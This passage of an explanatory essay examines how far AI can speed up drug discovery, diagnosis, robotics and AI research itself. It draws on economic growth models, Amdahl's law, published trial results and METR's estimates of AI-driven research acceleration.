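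Other narrow systems design new biological molecules. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates proteins meant to bind to a chosen target. Evo, a model trained on DNA instead of text, can write whole genomes for simple viruses. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports that researchers had to build and test about 300 of Evo's designs for viruses that infect bacteria to find the 16 that worked. These viruses have one of the smallest known genomes, and the ability to design them could also be misused.

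### Hypotheses and diagnoses

General-purpose models help more with choosing what to study. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) introduced Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, gives them ratings like those of chess players, and uses the best to generate new ones. For a type of leukaemia, it suggested existing drugs meant for other purposes, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory.

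In another test, the system took two days to propose an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. New Scientist later pointed out that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the group that contained an important clue. The test shows that AI can be useful for putting existing clues together very quickly, but not that it is better than the best biologists at having ideas.

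Genewein and colleagues imagine a world where almost anyone could run such a tournament of hypotheses for a few dollars. The leukaemia cells would grow no faster than they do now, so laboratories would soon have far more good ideas than they could test. Automated laboratories can help. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. But these were quick reactions in small wells, and mice and patients take longer to respond to treatment.

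AI has a better claim to be superhuman at diagnosis, but the best-known study did not compare it with the best doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI or doctor received a short description of the case, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system was right in about 80 percent of cases, and in up to 85.5 percent when cost mattered less. Twenty-one experienced British and American doctors averaged 20 percent on a subset of the cases.

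These doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues during the study, whereas a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. The cases were also rare and puzzling, so the results don't show how often the system would give a healthy person a frightening diagnosis. The medical knowledge came from OpenAI's general model o3, which scored 78.6 percent without Microsoft's added software. That software mainly cut costs by ordering fewer tests.

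### AI-designed drugs in trials

Whether AI has made better drugs depends on trials, and those with results so far give a mixed picture.

| Drug | What AI or computation contributed | Disease | Trial | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | proposed a new use for an arthritis drug | Covid-19 | phase 3 | 1,525 | missed its main goal, but 8% died against 13% on placebo; later approved |
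| Zasocitinib | simulation and machine learning helped find the molecule | psoriasis | phase 3 | about 1,800 in two trials | met the main goals |
| Rentosertib | chose the target and designed the molecule | lung fibrosis | phase 2a | 71 | lung capacity improved at the highest dose |
| BEN-2293 | chose the target | eczema | phase 2a | 91 | no benefit over placebo |
| REC-994 | found a possible use by analysing images of cells | malformed blood vessels in the brain | phase 2 | 62 | appeared safe, but early signs of benefit did not last |

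Zasocitinib is the most advanced new molecule in the table. Its owner, Takeda, announced the phase 3 results in December 2025. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, because its discovery relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules. Rentosertib is a clearer example of an AI drug. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that after 12 weeks the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo had lost 20. With groups this small, the real difference could be much larger or close to nothing.

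*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2 only four of ten had, which is no clear improvement on the usual 29 percent. One would expect these results if AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but not yet much better than people at knowing which target matters in a disease. If 87.5 percent of drugs passed phase 1 and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 13 percent of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 8 percent.

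### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. Amodei defines powerful AI as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. These systems would do the whole job of a biologist, including planning experiments and telling people or robots how to carry them out.

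Amodei argues that a few discoveries a year drive most of biology's progress, and that small groups of talented people make many of them, often long after they first became possible. For example, the bacterial defence system CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene-editing tool. More talent could shorten such gaps. Amodei concedes that experiments take time, that some depend on the results of others, and that laws slow progress, so the essay predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one.

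Clinical trials seem to contradict the prediction, because a drug that enters phase 1 today will take longer than ten years on average to reach patients. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support this. Suppose a trial compares a drug with placebo in two equal groups, and *h* is the rate of heart attacks among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual standard, the trial has to continue until about

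42 / (ln *h*)²

patients have had heart attacks. A drug that prevents a fifth of them (*h* = 0.8) needs about 840, and a drug that prevents half needs fewer than 90. With 4,000 patients, of whom 5 percent would have a heart attack each year without treatment, the weaker drug's trial would last nearly five years and the stronger one's about seven months.

Even a better drug needs a trial large and long enough to reveal its side effects. A trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. If the side effect appears only after two years, the trial has to last at least that long. A trial of a treatment for ageing would also have to run long enough to show whether people lived longer, unless researchers found an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted how long people would live.

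Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a medicine can be developed when almost all the conditions are favourable. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Governments had paid for factories in advance, companies had overlapped steps that usually follow one another, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trial soon had enough cases. Even so, nearly all the time was spent after the design was settled, so a perfect designer could have saved only two days.

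Intelligence can still speed up medicine without shortening trials. If AI chose targets so well that 58 percent of drugs passed phase 2 instead of 29 percent, twice as many would reach the market from the same number of trials. Amodei's prediction is plausible for discoveries, but for it to hold for treatments available to patients, drugs would have to be much more effective and regulators would have to be willing to approve them based on shorter trials. Even then, ten years may be too short for diseases that progress slowly.

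### Moravec's paradox

Biological experiments also require manual work, which robots have long done less well than computers reason. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both well without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because humans are not very good at it.

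Another explanation is a lack of data. People have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a bag. According to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), the data for training robots are 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the text on the internet. The paper also reports that a trained robot model's success rate can fall from 95 percent to below 30 percent when its surroundings change modestly. If data are the main problem, the weakness could disappear within years, once companies collect enough data or learn to train robots with less.

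Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 thought the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

### How language models came to control robots

Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. A language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with fetching a rag, and separate software moved the robot. The language model could identify a placemat as a poor substitute for a rag but couldn't close a gripper, and movement turned out to be harder than planning.

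In 2023 Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns a camera image and an instruction directly into numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. Its largest version ran on four chips outside the robot and could send the robot only one to three commands a second.

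Many systems now use separate models to plan tasks and control the robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, talks to people and plans tasks that last several minutes, while a faster action model controls the robot's body. The planner is a general reasoner, but the action model still needs training on robots.

General models seemed unlikely to manage without a separate action model. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested several general models in July, most of them Anthropic's. When the models had to direct each movement of a simulated arm, they finished at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. None could get a humanoid robot up from the floor. The models did much better when they supervised an action model, but their supervision slightly worsened results on tasks the action model could do alone.

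The models were also 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a legged robot upright, which takes about 83 adjustments a second. They managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models produced each adjustment, which would be impossible with a real robot that was falling over.

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra was directing robot arms without an action model. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes, and by its fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams reports that Astra briefly led a robot-control test called RoboDojo, ahead of models built for the purpose. It still paused for seconds before each movement, and the Yale researcher Haoxiang You called it "not very useful" for now. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton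 doubts that such models will take over everything, because they react slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on board a robot that might lose its internet connection.

### What robots can do now

The most detailed recent test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gives each model control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and programs it has written. It then tries the task in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

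Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model put even one piece of laundry into the washing machine. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, as the models could work out a checkmate or a sum but could not load laundry, which most ten-year-olds can do.

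A separate test in October found the same division. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four general models lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

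The specialised models have made progress too. In November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apptronik humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, quoted by 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, said this took only a few weeks of extra training and that performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real line.

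This is a strong result for one task in a working factory. But as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the rate is almost certainly above 94 percent. If the figure is a success rate per bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift would make about 40 mistakes that someone would have to fix.

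Robot hands remain a weak point. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous version, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts, tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent and screwed in a bulb in only 36 percent. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, which people do mostly by touch. Google says the new version succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than its earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task. Even if the success rate for screwing in bulbs doubled, the robot would still fail in more than a quarter of attempts.

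These weaknesses may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, which tracks the odds that the best system beats an older reference model. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. A ninefold rise would take a system from winning 50 percent of the time to winning 90 percent. General language models now hold the top two places. On the five tests Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in those three months.

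This looks more like a capability threshold than anything in the records of general progress, although it is confined to one field. It is also evidence for Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves many skills together. OpenAI had promoted Astra for office work and 3D modelling, and its skill with robots seems to have developed alongside those abilities. But nobody outside the company knows whether Astra's training included robots, so OpenAI may also have worked on robotics directly.

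Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, at about $12 per task. A person paid $20 an hour would cost less on any task that takes them under 36 minutes, so robots could become competent some time before they are worth using.

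### Would superintelligence remove the delays?

A superintelligence would remove the time people spend thinking, and it could prevent many of the failures that come from not understanding a disease. It could also run more experiments in parallel, but it would still have to wait to see whether a tumour grew back after treatment. Simulating patients might eventually replace some trials, but developers would first need years of data from real patients to check the simulation. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing.

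Regulation is somewhere in between. Governments can shorten reviews and let trials overlap, as they did for Covid-19, and a run of extremely effective drugs would give them a reason to. A superintelligence could make a good case for these changes, but people would still have to agree to them.

Whether poor robots would delay a threshold depends on the threshold. Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet them without being able to fold a shirt. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work, so it is harder to meet without robots. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the feedback threshold needs few robots at first, though it may need more later to build chip factories and power plants.

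Weak robots would delay the impact threshold more than any other, but people can stand in for robots. A superhuman biologist could direct a laboratory technician through an earpiece, and a superhuman engineer could do the same on a building site. That would be enough to transform a field where good decisions are scarce but labour is not, though not enough for the very fast industrial growth that some forecasts describe. Damon Binder's solar power system, for example, could grow that fast only with abundant robots to build it. Even if a new model made robots fully competent overnight, somebody would still have to manufacture millions of them, and the first ones would come from factories that people run.

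## Whether automating AI research creates a tipping point

AI research needs no patients and few robots, so the delays that hold back medicine would hardly slow it at first. It is also the one narrow field whose product is better AI, so superhuman ability in this field alone might lead to general superintelligence. Good and Bostrom described this feedback long before anyone could measure it, and how strong it is remains an open question.

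Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can improve AI. First, it can write better code and create better designs, such as for training methods or chips. Second, it can produce data that saves later systems effort, including proofs, software tools and worked solutions. AlphaZero improved this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. Third, a group of agents can divide up its work, which frees computing power for more agents. The counterparts in human history are genes, culture and cooperation, respectively. Human genes change slowly, but an AI system's code can change within hours, so better designs could matter more for AI than genetic change has for people since our species appeared.

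### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. A standard model from the economics of innovation says that

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much it helps to add researchers. At *λ* = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52 percent faster, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*), which falls as software improves unless research effort rises.

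While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so progress speeds up if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above one and slows down if it is below one. If *β* = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency makes growth 7 percent faster when *λ* = 0.6 (*r* = 1.2) and 7 percent slower when *λ* = 0.4 (*r* = 0.8).

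This is a true feedback threshold, but crossing it by a small margin makes little difference at first. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take seven and a half months when *r* is 1.2 and 14 months when *r* is 0.8.

The loop's starting speed matters at least as much. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that software efficiency triples every year, so ten doublings now take a little over six years. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, ten doublings would take about three and a half months in the example with *r* = 1.2 and about 17 months in the example with *r* = 0.8. The second is slower partly because its lower *λ* makes the extra researchers less useful. Either would be a huge change, although only the example with *r* = 1.2 is an explosion in the mathematical sense.

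### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times the growth rate of software. So *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, and researchers can estimate it from past data.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to several kinds of software and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts *r* above one. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden uses a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and also includes the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. Their model gives about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and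 about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The range includes values well on either side of the threshold, so both the sign and the size of the effect are uncertain. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew enormously. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments rather than extra researchers, research effort alone achieves less than calculated.

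Epoch AI raises the separate problem that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an explosion. Past growth rates can be used to estimate *r* but not *λ*. If *λ* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.1, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling of software speeds up growth by only 1.4 percent, so an explosion would be hard to notice for a long time. At that *λ*, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes the work only 1.7 times as fast, compared with 16 times at *λ* = 0.6.

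In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the idea of such a tipping point. Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will accelerate over a long period is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and physical limits will eventually stop any growth. Thorstad adds that intelligence need not grow as fast as the things that produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

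The last argument depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. The argument is still useful because *A* in the model measures how efficient software is, not what it can do. If each new ability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, even very fast growth in *A* would bring new abilities one by one.

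Evidence that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. According to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of research effort. In the same four decades or so, transistor counts doubled about 20 times, which implies an *r* of nearly 5. Chip research easily passed the test even though it got much harder. People were doing the research, and their number did not rise with the number of transistors, so there was no explosion.

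Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little more than a year. If spending stayed flat, computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year and the same increase would take nearly two years. The chip industry took four decades to increase its number of human researchers that much.

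### Chips and the rest of the economy

Besides improving software, better AI could design better chips and help build more chip factories. Forethought puts the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress alone at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production is the most likely to sustain it but probably also the slowest to start, since a chip factory takes years to build.

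*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so software can be part of an explosion even if its *r* is below one. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point where the growth equation goes to infinity.

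That result depends a good deal on AI research being fully automated. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, they may slow down the other nine tenths.

### When AI does only part of the work

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

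1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. The table takes *s* to be 100.

| Share of the work that AI does | Time for a project that used to take 100 days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times |

With 50 percent of the work automated, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. At 90 percent, the tenth still done by people takes up ten of the 11 days. If AI takes over another tenth of the work every year, the pace rises ninefold over the first nine years and another elevenfold in the tenth. Most of the speedup comes in that last year, even though automation advances at a constant rate and AI's capability never jumps.

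The same reasoning affects the feedback threshold. Suppose research effort *R* varies as *A*^*p*, where *p* is AI's share of the work and people do the rest. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(*pλ*−*β*), and progress accelerates only when *p* exceeds 1/*r*. At *r* = 1.2, AI would have to do more than about 83 percent of the work. This estimate is generous because it assumes that abundant AI work can partly make up for missing human work. If nothing can make up for it, the feedback loop can't start until AI can do practically everything in AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

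### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply a similar idea to the whole economy in "weak-link" models, where production requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks that improve slowly limit total output. If software makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes free and unlimited, output rises by only about 2 percent, by Amdahl's formula. When one task becomes cheap, people spend more of their money on the others, so the slow tasks become a larger part of the economy.

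The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Amdahl's formula corresponds to an elasticity of one half. At an elasticity of one, making 90 percent of tasks 100 times as productive would raise output 63-fold instead of ninefold.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a weak-link model to the history of automation in the United States. They find that automation makes growth accelerate over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

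The models of Jones and Tonetti and of Davidson and colleagues differ less in structure than in their results, which seem to contradict each other. Both include bottlenecks, but Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past, while Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Historical data are a sensible starting point for tasks that need new machines in thousands of workplaces, but a poor guide to research inside an AI company, where a new model can take over a task on the day it is released.

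### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need computers to test its ideas. If a typical large experiment uses 1 percent of a company's computers for a day, the company can run 100 of them a day, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, but they would still be limited to 100 a day.

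Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how serious this limit is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. When they counted total research computing, the two were good substitutes, so limited computing power would not prevent an explosion. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of the best current models, researchers could hardly replace computing power.

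Whether automating AI research creates a tipping point depends on whether important discoveries require full-size experiments. If methods that work on small models usually work on big ones, automated researchers can rely on small experiments. If not, the growth of computing power limits how fast they can make progress. The data can't show which is true, because they cover only four companies over a decade and both are plausible accounts of how research works.

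Eth and Davidson consider this obstacle and a second one, that training each new generation of AI can take months. They think workarounds are plausible, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a company run ten times as many experiments of the same quality, or finish a three-month training run in about nine days. Training would get shorter only if companies used the gain for that, and so far they have mostly used efficiency gains to train more capable models.

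### Measured speed-ups

In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A later METR study found that developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

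Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Lifland and colleagues note that in the company's surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. They suspect that employees overestimate the speed-up, but a constant exaggeration would not explain such a steep rise.

When coding gets faster, research as a whole speeds up by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, Amdahl's formula implies that all the work together becomes 1.6 times as fast. That is close to Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour in general.

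The most ambitious measurement is METR's November 2026 assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had been roughly twice as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's central estimate from Anthropic's capabilities index was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

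METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

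Anthropic was more cautious at first, saying publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of research due to AI as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

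In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (One way to get that number is to apply METR's 80 percent to the logarithm of the speed-up, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before the update, even their most aggressive model put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. The 1.7 estimate was their main reason for expecting superhuman AI researchers much sooner.

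They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. This is because, by Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, software efficiency grows about threefold a year and the computing power behind it about 3.75-fold. If AI speeds up only the software part, that part has to advance two and a half times as fast for the total to advance 1.7 times as fast. At *λ* = 0.6, this takes nearly five times the research effort. At the same *λ*, a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 17 percent faster.

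The estimates therefore conflict. Either researchers gain much more from AI than Greenblatt thought, or AI also helps in ways that their productivity does not capture, such as by producing training data, or METR's figure overstates AI's contribution. A single jump from the larger Mythos models, as dprkay suggested, would also leave less for AI research automation to explain. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot choose between these explanations.

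When AI takes over work from people, research effort rises and progress speeds up even if *r* is well below one, so a doubled pace would not show that the feedback threshold is near, either. Only in an explosion does progress keep accelerating after AI has taken over nearly all the work. Nobody can observe that yet, so the measured speed-ups are evidence of how fast the loop would start, but little evidence of whether it would sustain itself.

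The public might not see the tipping point when it happens. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at AI research for internal use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have more incentive to believe in them.

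### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam has argued for over a decade that self-improvement need not become a runaway process. In the 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, he pointed out that superhuman organisations already work to improve themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and enormous numbers of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This feedback helped to keep Moore's law going, but each doubling still took roughly the same amount of time.

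Intel is a good example of a feedback loop that includes people. Its computers got thousands of times faster but its engineers did not, so by Amdahl's law the engineers limited the speed of the whole process. We can't infer from this example what would happen if the processors could also replace the engineers.

Naam (2026) found that AI handles far shorter tasks in daily work at OpenAI and Google than METR's tests predict, which suggests that AI can't fully automate AI research soon. An intelligence explosion would have to start at companies like these. If AI there still needs people to define tasks, check results and rescue failed projects, its share of the work is far from 100 percent, and the late surge in the Amdahl table is still some way off.

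Naam's distrust of tests also applies to METR's estimate, which covers progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could be improving its models' scores twice as fast without improving their judgment twice as fast. But AI can speed up research without finishing long projects alone. A researcher who can hand over a hundred one-hour tasks a week gains a great deal, even if the AI fails at every ten-hour task. Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that AI is about to run a research laboratory without people, but weaker against the claim that people using AI already work much faster.

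### Fast progress without the loop

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that technology could advance extremely fast even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. Human research effort grows by roughly 4 percent a year. The number of AI researchers that the world's computers could run grows about 25-fold a year, because there are more computers and each can run more copies of a given model. Once AI can do a researcher's job, total research effort will grow at a rate much closer to 25-fold a year. They think this could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

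Suppose AI contributes 1 percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. After one year it contributes 25 percent as much as people, which is noticeable but not dramatic. After two years it contributes more than six times as much, and after three more than 150 times as much. At *λ* = 0.6 the pace of research would then be about 21 times what people would achieve alone. The apparent tipping point comes only from AI's steadily growing contribution overtaking the human contribution, which hardly grows.

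This argument needs weaker assumptions than the argument for an explosion, since it only extends existing trends for a few years. But part of the 25-fold growth comes from better algorithms, which will be harder to find unless research effort rises too, and part comes from investment, which can't multiply forever. If growth fell to fourfold a year, AI's contribution would take a little over three years to rise from 1 percent of people's contribution to equal it, and about seven years in total to reach 150 times it. The calculation also covers only the intellectual side of research, not the experiments.

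### What could slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence, along with what might overcome each.

| Friction | Why progress might slow | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | people don't write good new text as fast as models need it | data that AI generates through practice, search or simulation |
| Cost and resources | investment, chips or energy can't keep growing fast enough | income from AI, and more efficient systems |
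| Limits of neural networks | current training methods may not be enough for AGI | new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | the easy discoveries come first | more and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | models may only recombine concepts that people invented | learning from raw data and experiments, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation problem | nobody may be able to score superhuman general ability well or fast enough | AI that creates tests and helps people to judge |
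| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, misuse or public opposition may lead to limits | commercial and military competition |

They do not try to predict which of these frictions will matter. Several depend on one another. For instance, more artificial researchers could overcome the rising difficulty of research, but only if there is money and energy to run them. Reed's argument about missing data from other industries would come under the first friction. It concerns what AI learns to do more than how fast AI research goes.

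The abstraction barrier is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus and gravitation. If AI does need new concepts, it will have to test them against the physical world, and the speed of experiments will limit the pace of research. Recent proofs in mathematics show that AI can combine existing ideas in ways that surprise experts, but they don't settle whether it can invent a concept as new as force once was.

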